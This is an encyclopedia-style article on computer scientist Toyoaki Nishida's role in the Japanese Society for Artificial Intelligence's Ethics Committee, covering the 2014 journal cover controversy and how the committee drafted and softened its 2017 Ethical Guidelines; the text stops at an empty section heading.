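# Toyoaki Nishida and the Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

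## Nishida's posts in the society and his seat on the Ethics Committee

Toyoaki Nishida is a Japanese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence, especially conversation between people and machines. He was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) from 2010 to 2012 and later sat on its Ethics Committee. JSAI set up the committee in 2014 to discuss AI's effects on society, both internally and with the public. The committee's best-known work is the Ethical Guidelines of February 2017, nine articles on how AI researchers should conduct themselves. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee in those years. Nishida was one of its nine members and co-signed its main article with the other eight.

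### Who decides what in JSAI

JSAI dates from July 1986, when its first president took office. Its annual members' meeting holds the basic powers. JSAI's *2021 年定時社員総会（第 36 回）* (2021) lists six agenda items for the June 2021 meeting: the past year's activities, the expulsion of some individual members, the accounts and audit, the coming year's plan, the budget, and the choice of directors and auditors.

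Those directors make up the board, the body that can commit the society to a position. When Matsuo (2017) announced the Ethical Guidelines as chair of the committee that drafted them, he said the board had approved them.

According to JSAI's list of past presidents, every president from 1986 to 2024 served about two years. Presidents use the inaugural address to set a direction. Yoichi Motomura, speaking in the society's fortieth year, called for JSAI itself to become more "democratized" and to rely less on a few individuals. The directors and committees still have to carry out such plans.

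JSAI also has two periodicals, each with its own editor-in-chief. The *Transactions* publishes research papers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a bimonthly, is closer to a magazine. Yukino Baba, its editor-in-chief in 2026, says the editorial committee's members fill it with whatever interests them at the time. Its January 2014 cover was widely criticized for its picture of a female robot with a broom. If the editors had the same freedom then, they, not the president, chose that cover.

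A committee has less authority than any of these bodies. In June 2016 the Ethics Committee published a ten-item draft code of ethics for AI researchers, JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016). In a notice on the first page, the committee explained that it had prepared the text to collect opinions at a public session and that readers should not take it for the society's official view. The committee's nine members could write a code, publish it under the society's name and defend it in public, but JSAI had no code until the board voted.

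### Nishida's career and his offices in the society

Nishida studied at Kyoto University, where he received his doctorate in engineering in 1984 and taught until 1992. He was then a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology from 1993, the University of Tokyo from 1999, and Kyoto again from April 2004. He held the Kyoto post throughout his presidency and all his known work on the committee. In 2020 he moved to the University of Fukuchiyama as professor and dean of its informatics faculty, and he became a vice president there in 2022, according to *Program Officer (PO) NISHIDA Toyoaki*, a profile from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funds research.

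Nishida opened up the field of conversational informatics in 2003 and edited a book on it in 2007. The field treats conversation as something engineers can measure and then help to build. People talking face to face communicate a great deal through where they look, when they nod and how long they pause. A machine that picks up only the words cannot tell whether its partner is still interested. The publication list in researchmap's *西田 豊明*, Nishida's entry in a Japanese database of researchers, includes a 2011 paper in which Ishii, Nishida and two colleagues used gaze and head movement to estimate how engaged a person was in a conversation. In 2010, Huang, Nishida and colleagues built a quiz-playing agent that kept track of how several players at once were taking part. A group of papers from 2007 concerns "conversation quanta", pieces of recorded talk, including talk inside a car, that a system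 can store and reuse.

Nishida's work on machines that detect whether people are enjoying themselves is not ethics research, but it gave him a practical reason to care about how such machines affect people. He was also an associate editor of *AI & Society*, a journal on that subject, and had published in it regularly since at least 2007.

Nishida was the thirteenth president of JSAI, from 10 June 2010 to 14 June 2012. Biographical notes shorten this to fiscal 2010–11, because the Japanese fiscal year starts in April and the society changes presidents in early summer. He left office a year and a half before the disputed cover appeared and two and a half years before the Ethics Committee first met. Takahira Yamaguchi was president when the cover appeared, and Hitoshi Matsubara was president when the committee first met.

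researchmap lists Nishida as a JSAI director from 1988 to 1999, which would put him on the board from the society's second year. The entry may well combine several separate terms, and it is incomplete, since it omits his presidency. But it suggests that by 2014 he had more experience of JSAI's board than most of its members.

### What he was writing when the committee began

In 2014 Nishida also became research supervisor of a national funding programme on information technology in harmony with people, meant to serve what its title calls a "convivial society". That year he published an article in *情報管理*, a Japanese journal of information management, roughly titled in English "Information and communication technology that strengthens human and social abilities, with a focus on artificial intelligence". The fourteen-page article appeared in volume 57, number 8. The journal starts a new volume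 every April, which would date the article to November 2014, a few weeks before the committee's first meeting.

The title reflects Nishida's view of AI as a means of making people more capable, both individually (人間力, "human ability") and in their dealings with one another (社会力, "social ability"). The Japanese press at the time usually asked instead what machines would take away from people.

The two terms reappear in the committee's own work. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016), in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), the article that all nine members signed, cite Nishida's piece in their passage on education. They expect the ability to find problems and the ability to communicate to keep their value however far the technology advances, and they suggest that an age of AI will test people's human and social abilities anew. The emphasis shifts slightly from Nishida's title,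 in which the technology strengthens these abilities, to the joint article, in which people will need them because the technology has advanced. The two ideas are compatible, but only the first is clearly Nishida's.

### The committee of 2014

The Ethics Committee first met on the afternoon of 15 December 2014, for three hours according to JSAI (2016). JSAI's *倫理委員会の開催* (2016) lists twelve numbered meetings up to July 2017, with long gaps at first (none took place between October 2015 and March 2016) and a cluster around the drafting of the code. Two of the twelve were open discussions, held in public at the society's annual conference. The committee held a third open discussion, which was not numbered, in May 2017.

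Matsuo set out the committee's purpose in June 2016. According to JSAI's slides introducing the committee, its mission is to clarify the concepts behind AI's good and bad effects on society, then share and debate them with the public. The members were concerned that there was no agreed definition of "artificial intelligence" and that forecasts of its progress varied widely. AI was also in fashion, and they feared that someone outside the field would hastily publish "three principles of AI", modelled on the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. They did not want the subject to be used for politics or marketing, and saw that they could hardly prevent this unless researchers spoke publicly themselves. They offered a code of ethics as one concrete thing for people to debate.

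These slides date from a year and a half after the first meeting, so they may make the committee's thinking in 2014 look more orderly than it was. According to JSAI's English record of the 2017 open discussion, Matsuo recalled that the members had talked about what AI ethics was and found it hard to reach a single conclusion. The society's journal published an early account of the committee's work, with Matsuo as first author, in 2015 (volume 30, number 3, pages 358–364). Its title means "The activities of the JSAI Ethics Committee".

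Four of the nine members in 2016 came from outside AI research, which was unusual for a committee of engineers. The biographical notes with Matsuo and colleagues' article indicate why each might have been there.

- **Yutaka Matsuo** (University of Tokyo) worked on web mining and deep learning, and had been chair since 2014. Before that Matsuo had chaired the society's editorial committee in fiscal 2012–13, a period that takes in the January 2014 cover.
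- **Toyoaki Nishida** (Kyoto University) brought his work on conversation, his post at the funding programme and his past presidency.
- **Koichi Hori** (University of Tokyo) had been president immediately before Nishida, and an adviser to the society since 2010. Hori had spent years building AI as a tool for human creativity, and had come to doubt that it would remain a mere tool.
- **Hideaki Takeda** (National Institute of Informatics) studied knowledge sharing and the semantic web, the project of making web pages readable by machines.
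- **Hiromitsu Hattori** (Ritsumeikan University) built simulations of societies out of many interacting programs. The public reaction to the cover had turned Hattori's attention to AI and society, and Hattori helped to start AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility), a volunteer study group on the subject.
- **Arisa Ema** (University of Tokyo) was a scholar of science and technology studies, and another founder of AIR.
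- **Satoshi Hase** was a science-fiction novelist who had won the Japan SF Grand Prize in 2014, and who had begun to think about what AI would do to people who wanted no change at all.
- **Makoto Shiono** (Industrial Growth Platform, Inc.) had a law degree and advised companies and governments on strategy and on handling crises.
- **Katsue Nagakura** was a science writer and former reporter for the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business newspaper.

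From 2007 until March 2014, Hattori was an assistant professor in the Kyoto graduate school where Nishida held his chair, so the two worked in or near the same building when the cover dispute broke out. Any connection between this and either of them joining the committee is a guess.

### What a former president's seat amounted to

Nishida did not chair the committee, and there is no good reason to call him its founder. Matsuo and colleagues list Matsuo as chair from 2014 in an article that Nishida signed, and Nishida's own note there mentions his presidency but no office in the committee. Matsuo was still signing as chair on 28 February 2017. Nishida had left the presidency about two years before the society set up the committee, so he could not have founded it as president. He may have encouraged the idea, as others may have.

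JSAI's slides list Nishida first among the committee's members, Hori second, and Matsuo, the chair, seventh. The order looks like a courtesy to Nishida and Hori as former presidents, but a reader who did not know the field could easily mistake Nishida for the chair.

Formally, Nishida was one of nine members of a committee whose texts needed the approval of a board he no longer led. His own views are hard to identify because the committee wrote jointly. In a footnote to their 2016 article, Matsuo and colleagues explain that it grew out of the committee's discussions and that they were jointly stating opinions on which the committee had more or less agreed. They attribute one opinion to an author by name, Matsuo's argument about deep learning and Japanese manufacturing. Nishida appears only through the citation of his 2014 article.

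The seat may have carried more weight informally. Two members who had each run the society's board would be of some use to a committee that wanted the board to adopt a code, and society members still upset about a public quarrel might listen more readily to their own past presidents than to a novelist or a consultant. This is conjecture based on how institutions tend to behave, and nobody involved has said so on record. Hori, a past president who also had the formal title of adviser, was at least as well placed to have this influence.

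No public record of Nishida's departure from the committee has turned up, so the end of his membership is hard to date. He was on the panel at the open discussion of 24 May 2017 with six other members, while Ema and Nagakura moderated (JSAI, 2017). The committee met again that July. On 6 August 2018 it posted a greeting from a new chair and an updated list of members. The one-line entry for this on JSAI's notices page, *お知らせ*, contains no names. Nishida may have left with Matsuo at that change or stayed on longer. The committee was still active in June 2026, when it posted a set of proposals for the society's fortieth anniversary on JSAI's site.

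## The 2014 journal cover dispute and later disputes over research

JSAI publicly apologized for the cover of its journal eleven months before the Ethics Committee first met. Matsuo, the committee's future chair, was then the journal's editor-in-chief, and Takahira Yamaguchi was the society's president. Some later accounts treat the committee as a result of the dispute. This is probably partly true, but the evidence is weaker than the most confident accounts suggest.

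### A cover meant for people outside the field

Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) explained the redesign to readers of the January issue in *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal of JSAI*. They wanted people outside the society to pick up the journal. AI was popular again, thanks to Siri, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and matches between computers and professional players of shogi (Japanese chess). The two editors thought the society might have handled the last boom, in the 1980s, rather badly. They reasoned that most people cared nothing for a learned society but were curious about AI, so the *Journal of JSAI* became *Artificial Intelligence*. Yamaguchi liked the new name at once, and the board and the editorial committee approved it with almost no dissent.

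The journal's new name came with a new cover picture. The editors held an open design competition, which drew about 100 entries in four weeks. Directors, editors and members of the public voted, and one design came first by a wide margin among the editors and the public and second among the directors. Responsibility for the picture therefore extended well beyond the editors. Yamaguchi is recorded as approving only the name.

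AFP's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) described the winning design as showing an attractive, doe-eyed young woman with a sweeping brush in her hand and a thick cable plugged into her back. She held a book in her other hand. The cover had carried dense text and diagrams for decades.

Matsuo and Kurihara wrote that the picture's theme was "artificial intelligence in everyday life" and that it represented a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent. There had been many "quieter" entries, and they were nervous about this one. They admitted wondering whether it suited the journal and what past presidents would think. Nishida was a past president. Their worry seems to have been about dignity, and nothing in the preface suggests that anyone had asked how women would take the picture.

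### The criticism and the apology

Criticism of the cover spread on social media in December 2013, before the issue's printed date, and the BBC reported it. Critics objected that Japan's AI researchers, asked to picture their own subject, had chosen a servant and made the servant a young woman. Few of the critics' own words survive in English. An anonymous blog post, aramatheydidnt's *Illustrated cover of robotics journal accused of discriminating against women*, quotes the artist Sputniko! as calling the image "too horrible" and objecting to the robot's "hollow eyes", but it is a poor source for exact wording.

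In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, a critical study of government policy, Wright (2023) quotes the scholar Jennifer Robertson's view that the book in the picture presents learning as a distraction from a working woman's proper tasks. Wright also reports that critics on social media blamed the choice of cover on the society's membership and leadership, both of which were overwhelmingly male.

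The society's main defence, as Ema (2018) recalled in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, was that the figure was a vacuum cleaner drawn as a person. The preface gives the same explanation, so the society did not invent it afterwards. This explains why the figure is cleaning but not why it is female, since a vacuum cleaner has no sex. The preface itself describes the design as one "with a woman at the center".

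JSAI answered its critics on its website on 9 January 2014. AFP reported, without naming them, that the journal's chief editor and deputy had signed the statement. Matsuo was chief editor at the time. The statement denied any intention to discriminate against women but conceded that the design could be interpreted to mean that women should do the cleaning. The signatories regretted that a public academic body had not considered the matter more carefully. They added that AI is hard to draw because it has no physical form, and that the society would keep considering how a household robot should look.

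The apology was for carelessness and did not call the picture sexist. The point about physical form is fair, since anyone drawing AI has to invent a body for it, but the critics were objecting to the body the society had picked. AFP put the journal's sales at 3,000 to 3,500 copies, so most of the people arguing about the cover had probably never held one. AFP also noted that housework in Japan still fell overwhelmingly to women, which helps explain why so many people saw the picture the same way.

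### How the society studied its own quarrel

The next issue's contents page, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 2 (March. 2014)* (2014), lists a special feature of about 24 pages on the "flaming" of the cover, the word used in the feature's English title. Kurihara and Matsuo introduced it, and three articles followed.

Shinobu Ikeda, of Chiba University's Faculty of Letters, and Akiko Yamasaki, of Nara Women's University, wrote the opening article, *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* (2014). They approached the debate through visual representation studies, which examines how pictures portray people and what viewers learn from them. It was unusual for an engineering journal to give space to scholars who could discuss the image itself, whereas the editors' own statement had dealt with their intentions.

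Their article took up five pages. The other two articles, by researchers in computing, totaled about eighteen. Fujio Toriumi, Takeshi Sakaki and Naoki Okazaki mined tweets for opinions about the new cover, and Hirotaka Osawa asked how designers ought to anthropomorphize AI, drawing on findings about how readily people see human traits in things. Both subjects are reasonable, but most of the feature used a complaint about the society's conduct as material for the kind of research its members already did.

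A year after the disputed issue, the journal changed its cover design again. Osawa announced the change in January 2015 in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a five-page article at the front of the issue. The article also summarized the opinions and arguments about the old cover, including the case against it.

In 2015, Ema, Osawa, Hattori and a colleague presented the cover to an international audience as a case study. Their paper, *Ethics and Social Responsibility*, was presented at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers. They concluded that AI researchers in Japan lacked dialogue and collaboration with the social sciences and humanities, and that this might damage the public's view of AI research in the long run. They offered the case as a warning to researchers elsewhere.

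The diagnosis is plausible. There is no record of anyone raising an objection about gender, despite about 100 designs, three groups of voters and two nervous editors, and someone who studied images of women professionally would very likely have raised one. But this is a single case, and Ema and Hattori were not neutral analysts. They had already started a group to supply the missing dialogue, so they had reason to see its absence as the main cause. Having more women among the directors and editors might have prevented the cover just as well.

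### Whether the dispute led to the Ethics Committee

That group was AIR, and its formation is the best-documented consequence of the dispute. According to Hattori's biographical note in the 2016 article by Matsuo and colleagues, AIR grew out of the reaction to the cover. Ema likewise dates the group's first conversations to 2014, after the incident. Ema's post at Kyoto University's Hakubi Center, held from 2012 until spring 2015, overlapped with Hattori's time at Kyoto, which may be how they came to work together.

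AIR brought AI and robotics researchers together with a philosopher, an anthropologist and specialists in sociology and law. One of its projects was a technology assessment of about 130 pages for the National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament. Its members studied, among other things, a hotel staffed by robots. The managers had hoped machines would do the cleaning, but could use them only in the corridors. People still cleaned the rooms because guests complained about a single hair.

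The dispute's role in the creation of the Ethics Committee is less clear. Wright makes the strongest claim, calling Japan's official work on AI ethics "the direct result of a sexism debacle" at JSAI. Wright says that Ema successfully lobbied the society to set up the committee amid the backlash, and that worry about how people might use AI was not the main impetus. For the lobbying, Wright cites the committee's own 2015 article about its activities and a 2018 text by Ema.

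Ema was more careful in a talk in May 2018. She said that because of the criticism "the JSAI started to think about their social responsibility", and that the society then organized an ethics committee and released guidelines. A listener would naturally infer that the first led to the second, but Ema did not quite say so, and she did not mention any lobbying of her own. Still, she was a member of the committee and had followed the dispute closely, so her account is good evidence that it changed attitudes in the society.

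In JSAI's slides of June 2016, Matsuo gave the other motive, the fear that outsiders would hastily issue "three principles of AI", and did not mention the cover. This is weaker evidence against Wright than it looks. Such principles seemed imminent in 2016, which explains why the committee wrote a code then but explains less well why the society wanted a committee in 2014. Matsuo had also been the editor responsible for the cover, so he had an obvious reason not to mention it while introducing a code of ethics to the public.

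The joint article of 2016 does not settle what prompted the committee either. Matsuo and colleagues place it among other new bodies concerned with AI and ethics. They open with a fatal Tesla crash and with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had praised Hitler, but both date from 2016 and cannot have prompted a committee that first met in December 2014. The cover dispute is mentioned only in Hattori's biographical note at the end.

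Wright points out that the committee's Ethical Guidelines do not mention sexism or gender discrimination, although they had at first seemed intended to prevent a repeat of the scandal. Wright takes this as a failure to face the original complaint, but it could equally mean that the members never saw the cover as their main concern.

The two motives overlap more than the rival accounts suggest. In the January 2014 preface, before their apology, Matsuo and Kurihara wrote that the society should give the public proper information about AI and get its research understood correctly. The redesign was an attempt to do that, and it went badly. When Matsuo argued in 2016 that researchers needed a voice in society, he was pursuing the same aim more cautiously. Most likely, the society already wanted to speak to the public, and the dispute taught some of its members that they would have to talk about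 ethics when they did. Ema's testimony supports this, as does the overlap in people. The editor of the disputed issue became the committee's chair, and two founders of AIR joined the committee. But no published decision of the board gives the cover as its reason, and eleven months passed between the apology and the first meeting, so there may have been other causes.

No comment by Nishida on the cover has been found. He did not write for the March 2014 feature, and the 2016 article he co-signed mentions the dispute only in another member's biography. It is not known whether the dispute was related to his joining the committee.

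### Later disputes

The society's annual conference in May 2017, where the committee held its open discussion, included a paper on filtering obscene text. Most existing filters work on whole websites or pages. The researchers wanted one that could remove single sentences and leave the rest readable, so they began by analysing the kinds of obscene expression in novels from Pixiv, a site where amateurs post drawings and fiction. A table in the paper listed the novels' web addresses and genres and the writers' user names.

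The table was the problem because it made people who had posted stories for other fans identifiable as examples in a study of harmful language. A story being online does not settle whether a researcher may use it in this way. The Ethical Guidelines, then three months old, included respect for privacy, but when Matsuo announced them for JSAI, he had said there was no immediate plan for a system to check submitted manuscripts against them. No statement by the Ethics Committee about the paper has turned up.

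The committee did respond publicly to the next dispute. According to JSAI's slides for a January 2020 symposium, an unnamed "AI researcher" (the quotation marks are in the original) blamed machine learning for their own discriminatory remarks in November 2019. On 10 December, the committee and two machine-learning groups from other Japanese societies issued the *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* (2019). They did not mention the researcher and instead cited a 2018 case in which Amazon abandoned a hiring system because its decisions were biased against women.

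The signatories mainly argued that machine learning is "nothing more than a tool" and that people decide whether and how to use it. A learning program makes predictions from past examples. If an employer has mostly hired men, the program may carry that preference forward, and people have to step in if they want something better. The signatories wrote that society decides what counts as fair, but researchers can help by stating the possible meanings precisely. For example, an employer might want to accept equal shares of men and women, or to make equally few mistakes about each, and these aims can conflict.

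The tool argument works well against someone who blames a program for their own words, but less well in a case like Amazon's, where the bias may have come from old data without anyone intending it. The signatories partly addressed this problem by spreading the duty to understand the risks across engineers, users, managers and society as a whole, though each could easily leave such a broad duty to the others.

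They also limited the statement to machine learning. They explained in the slides that "artificial intelligence" can mean anything from a system of hand-written rules to an imaginary machine with human traits, and that a useful discussion needs a narrower subject.

More than 300 people, many of them from companies, attended the symposium in Tokyo on 9 January 2020. Hideaki Takeda, a member since the early years, now chaired the committee and spoke for it. Nishida did not speak. Ema wrote in JSAI's report on the event that she had warned that principles conflict in practice, privacy with safety and fairness with accuracy. The panel also discussed the limits of law and agreed that a form of discrimination is not trivial merely because it is legal or because policymakers are not discussing it.

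In February 2021 the committee held an online symposium on diversity and inclusion, shifting its focus from the fairness of programs to the people who write them. The symposium followed from the 2020 event and from seven articles in the journal's September 2020 issue, on subjects including gender, nationality and the characters that designers give to AI agents. No new dispute seems to have prompted it. Yoji Kiyota, who planned the symposium, chaired the journal's editorial committee, as Matsuo had when the 2014 cover appeared.

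The speakers discussed barriers to women in research that changing the journal's cover could not remove. According to JSAI's *【開催報告】シンポジウム「AI研究コミュニティのダイバーシティ＆インクルージョン」* (2021), Takayuki Itoh of Ochanomizu University said that men typically make up 80 to 90% of students in computing departments, and that unease about this may keep women from applying. Mayumi Bono of the National Institute of Informatics said that the years when researchers build their careers are also the years for having children. Takako Hashimoto of Chiba University of Commerce said that in the IEEE, the international engineers' association, women made up 13.7% of members worldwide and 4% in Japan.

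## How the committee wrote the Ethical Guidelines and what they bind

The Ethical Guidelines apply to JSAI's members, but JSAI set up no procedure for members who ignore them. The committee worked on the guidelines from its first meeting in December 2014 until the board approved them in February 2017. It showed the public a stricter version in June 2016, and most of the later changes lightened the members' duties.

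### From definitions to researchers' conduct

According to JSAI's Japanese record of the May 2017 open discussion, the members could not agree on what AI ethics was, or even on what AI was, so they decided to write an ethics for researchers first and use it as a base. The English version, JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017), says they agreed to create "a research project on ethics", apparently a mistranslation.

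Writing rules for researchers had a practical advantage because JSAI knew who its members were. Rules about AI systems would have needed a definition of AI to make clear which systems they covered. However, JSAI's rules did not apply to companies selling AI or people using it unless they belonged to the society.

Matsuo told the 2017 audience that JSAI had created the committee because the public was paying more attention to AI. Someone who sent in a comment before the session had heard instead that the committee began with the cover dispute.

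The committee presented its ten-item draft code at the annual conference on 6 June 2016 and then took comments online. According to Matsuo's announcement of February 2017, specialists in ethics and the journal's editorial committee also commented, and the committee used all these comments to revise the text in December 2016. In his May 2017 talk, Matsuo said instead that the editors and the board commented on the December text, and that the committee revised it again before the board approved it. The editors may have commented twice. If the later account is right, the board helped shape the wording before voting on it.

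### The draft against the final text

The committee merged several items, added two, and changed the title from 倫理綱領 (code of ethics) to 倫理指針 (ethical guidelines). The comparison below is based on the Japanese texts.

| Draft code, June 2016 | Ethical Guidelines, February 2017 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Article 1 | Members "endeavour" to remove threats to human safety; the draft required them to |
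| 2. Honest conduct | Article 6 | The "duty" to explain technical limits becomes a plain statement that members explain them |
| 3. Fairness | Article 4 | The list of forbidden grounds for discrimination disappears; members "take care" not to discriminate |
| 4. Self-improvement | Article 8 | Members also support others who want to improve |
| 5. Verifying and warning | Article 7 | Almost none |
| 6. Enlightening society | Article 8 | Members hold a dialogue with the public and learn from it |
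| 7. Obeying the law | Article 2 | The clause on laws that researchers judge out of step with the technology disappears |
| 8. Respect for others | Article 2 | The duty to repair accidental harm and the ban on unauthorized access disappear |
| 9. Privacy | Article 3 | Members follow the relevant law; the draft itself required consent before anyone reused personal data for a new purpose |
| 10. Accountability | Article 7 | Members "endeavour" to prevent misuse and to protect people who report it |
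| No equivalent | Article 5 | New article on safety, control, confidentiality and information for users |
| No equivalent | Article 9 | New article asking AI itself to follow the Guidelines |

The committee also narrowed the code's coverage. Under the draft, every AI researcher and developer would have vowed to obey the code, although JSAI had no authority over most of them. The final text covers JSAI's members and commits them only to "take care" to follow it.

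In the draft's preamble, the committee warned that research could harm society whether or not the researchers intended it. By February 2017, the preamble listed only misuse and abuse as sources of harm. This was a narrower warning, since a system like Amazon's hiring program can do harm without anyone misusing it. The committee kept part of the point in Article 4, under which members acknowledge that AI may bring unfairness and inequality.

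### The duty to verify and warn

Item 5 of the draft, a single sentence, required AI researchers and developers to verify the results of the AI they developed and to warn society of potential dangers. The committee moved this sentence into Article 7 almost word for word, replacing "AI researchers and developers" with "members of JSAI". It kept the word "must" but weakened most of the surrounding text.

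If a member builds a program that imitates voices and finds that it can fool people over the telephone, the member has to warn the public under both versions. Neither version specifies how serious a danger must be, whom to tell, or whether to give the warning before publishing the research. Under Article 5, members should also pay attention to necessary confidentiality, which an employer could cite as a reason to keep quiet.

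If a stranger used the program for fraud, the draft would have required the member to demand an explanation and, if it was unsatisfactory, to take steps to stop the misuse. Under Article 7, members need only try to take preventive steps and do not have to confront anyone. The draft procedure was perhaps unrealistic, because a researcher who has put code online has little control over the people who download it.

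The change matters more for a colleague who discovers the fraud and reports it. Under the draft, such a person must not suffer for it, but now members endeavour to prevent this. Both clauses cover only people who find or report misuse, so they promise no protection to someone who warns of a danger before anybody has exploited it, even though the first sentence of Article 7 requires such warnings.

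### Why "must" became "endeavour"

Shun Tutiya, a panelist from Japan's national institution for academic degrees, had given the committee one reason for caution at the June 2016 session. Tutiya's slides, which JSAI published, open with the question of why AI researchers must not yet talk about the ethics of AI. Tutiya argued that researchers had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their results, and that they were only one part of the society in which AI would exist. They therefore needed a code before they could say much about anything else.

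Tutiya thought the code's main purpose was to show that AI research takes place within society. He believed researchers had to declare that they were not a cult, much as doctors do with the Hippocratic oath. Such a code should show that they accept both the ethics they share with other citizens and the special duties of experts. Tutiya put the draft's items on harm, law, privacy and fairness under the citizen's ethics, and those on honesty, warning, public education, accountability and self-improvement under the expert's. He listed the draft's first item, contribution to humanity, under neither.

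Tutiya also said that the items about experts overlapped and needed sorting out, and that the draft lacked a "meta-clause" by which researchers would promise to follow the code and make others follow it. Tutiya thought the draft could take more account of what is peculiar to AI as a technology, and that the committee should not declare things that researchers could not do. More concrete guidelines for action, Tutiya suggested, could deal with the details.

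The committee acted on some of Tutiya's advice. It merged overlapping items, and Article 9 addresses what is peculiar to AI, though Tutiya may not have had anything like that article in mind. The committee did not add a promise to make others comply. The softer verbs fit Tutiya's advice not to promise the impossible, since no researcher can guarantee to remove every threat to human safety. But Tutiya had paired that advice with more detailed rules, and the committee's later announcements show no sign of any.

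According to Takeda, the board softened "should" to "endeavour". This fits Matsuo's recollection that the board commented on the December text. The board may have shared Tutiya's worry about impossible promises, or it may have been reluctant to impose firm duties on the members who elect it. Without a published copy of the December text, outsiders cannot tell which changes came from the board.

The English translation loses some of the softening in the Japanese, so foreign readers have been judging a stricter document than the one Japanese members read. In the English version, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, members "need to eliminate" threats to human safety, and people who report misuse shall suffer no loss. In the English preamble, members undertake to comply with the Guidelines, whereas in the Japanese they take care to use them as a guide.

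The Japanese version still contains some firm duties. Members must respect the law and contracts, must not harm others by violating their information or property, and must handle personal data properly. Japanese law already requires most of this. The duty to verify and warn most clearly goes beyond the law, and JSAI has not announced any way of checking whether members fulfil it.

When announcing the Guidelines, Matsuo said openly that they were not meant to be put into practice immediately and that there was no pressing plan to check manuscripts or particular research projects. If most of the public and most members wanted a practical process, the committee would review the text through further dialogue. Matsuo did not explain how the committee would determine whether most people in both groups wanted one.

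### How the Guidelines compared with other documents of 2017

By the committee's open discussion in May 2017, governments and other organizations had published a series of documents on AI and society over about six months. Ema compared five of them using three categories adapted from neuroethics, a field that covers both the ethics of brain science and the study of how the brain makes moral judgments.

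She used "research ethics" to mean the duties of any scientist, such as social responsibility and avoiding misconduct. "AI ethics" covered the principles for developing AI and AI's effects on law, the economy and society, which engineers cannot work out alone. "Ethical AI" meant machines that behave morally themselves, which reopens questions about rights, autonomy and how people relate to machines.

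According to JSAI, Ema placed the Ethical Guidelines mostly under research ethics, although Matsuo noted that Article 9 fell under ethical AI. The other four documents belonged mainly to AI ethics:

- The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was preparing development guidelines for engineers, and dealt separately with the effects on users.
- The Cabinet Office had issued a report in March 2017 in response to public anxiety, arranged by topic and case.
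- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had condensed dozens of earlier documents into the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in January.
- The IEEE had published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, with eight topics over 138 pages.

The Institute and the IEEE addressed funders and lawyers as well as engineers, and they too discussed ethical AI, including machines with general intelligence.

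By this comparison, JSAI's document was the narrowest of the five. That suited a learned society, which can ask its members to behave well but cannot regulate an industry. The guidelines also left out subjects that the public wanted covered. About half of the audience at the May 2017 session came from outside the society, and the committee collected comments through an online form before and during the session.

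In the comments listed in JSAI's Japanese record, several people noticed omissions, especially military research and "dual use", the problem that one technology may serve both civilian and military ends. Others asked whether the committee was confusing present AI with future AI, how it had chosen the order of the articles, and whether the Guidelines would constrain members' research. One person wanted legal scholars and ethicists to join the discussion, as they had at the IEEE. Another wanted the committee to talk with JSAI's members as well as with society. Someone else found the text too difficult and thought even eight items were too many.

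### Dialogue first, or reassurance

Matsuo defended the modest text as a preliminary policy meant to enable fruitful dialogue between JSAI and the public. The committee hoped that stating the obvious, that researchers work for society's benefit, would give the public a reason to talk to them. Matsuo quoted Tutiya's remark that researchers should first make it known that "they are not mad scientists", and said it accurately described the committee's intentions.

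Wright objects to this in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, treating the Guidelines as an early case of a wider fault in how Japanese policymakers use ELSI (the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology). The approach began with a programme attached to the Human Genome Project in the United States in 1990, and Japanese policymakers adopted it in the 2000s. Drawing on work by Mikami and colleagues, Wright argues that in Japan it makes ethics a separate job, done after the technical work to help the public accept the results.

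Wright sees a "deficit model" behind this, the assumption that people object to a technology because they do not understand it. In Wright's reading, the committee treated the anger of 2014 as a misunderstanding to clear up, although the critics had a legitimate complaint about sexism. Wright also argues that references to robots from comics and to future AI drew attention away from present harms and left researchers free to carry on as before. Wright calls the national pattern "ethics-washing", the adoption of principles for show.

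Wright studied official documents and interviewed three members of the government's expert committees in 2021. These sources are good evidence about the government, but Wright's case about JSAI relies largely on the final Guidelines and Matsuo's announcement. Wright also attributes the "mad scientists" remark to a member of the committee, but Tutiya, who made it, was a guest on the panel. This hardly weakens Wright's point, since Matsuo endorsed the remark.

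The draft code, which Wright does not discuss, gives a more mixed picture. Its sixth item followed the deficit model almost exactly. Researchers were to "enlighten" society and assert what they believed to be right when society had a mistaken idea of AI. The committee recognized this fault, dropped the item and, at least on paper, corrected it. Under Article 8, members accept that society has many voices, learn from them earnestly and maintain a dialogue. Danit Gal of the IEEE, a guest in May 2017, thought this emphasis on learning from the public set JSAI apart from other organizations.

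The draft's wording on discrimination strengthens Wright's criticism. Its third item forbade discrimination based on race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. Before the board adopted the rules, the committee replaced this list with a general promise in Article 4 to take care not to discriminate, which removed the only explicit mention of sex. JSAI had recently apologized for a cover that many people found sexist. The general rule does still cover sex, and the committee may only have wanted a shorter text.

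The Guidelines may have had some influence through the government, though JSAI seems to have contributed people and questions more than wording. According to Wright, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications drew on the Ethics Committee when setting the agenda for its own expert group, which convened in October 2016 and had several of the same members. The group's principles and the Guidelines both cover privacy, security, fairness and accountability. Members of the group told Wright that their work had shaped the principles the OECD adopted in 2019, but one of them traced the group's own principles to the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute.

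### What the committee did next

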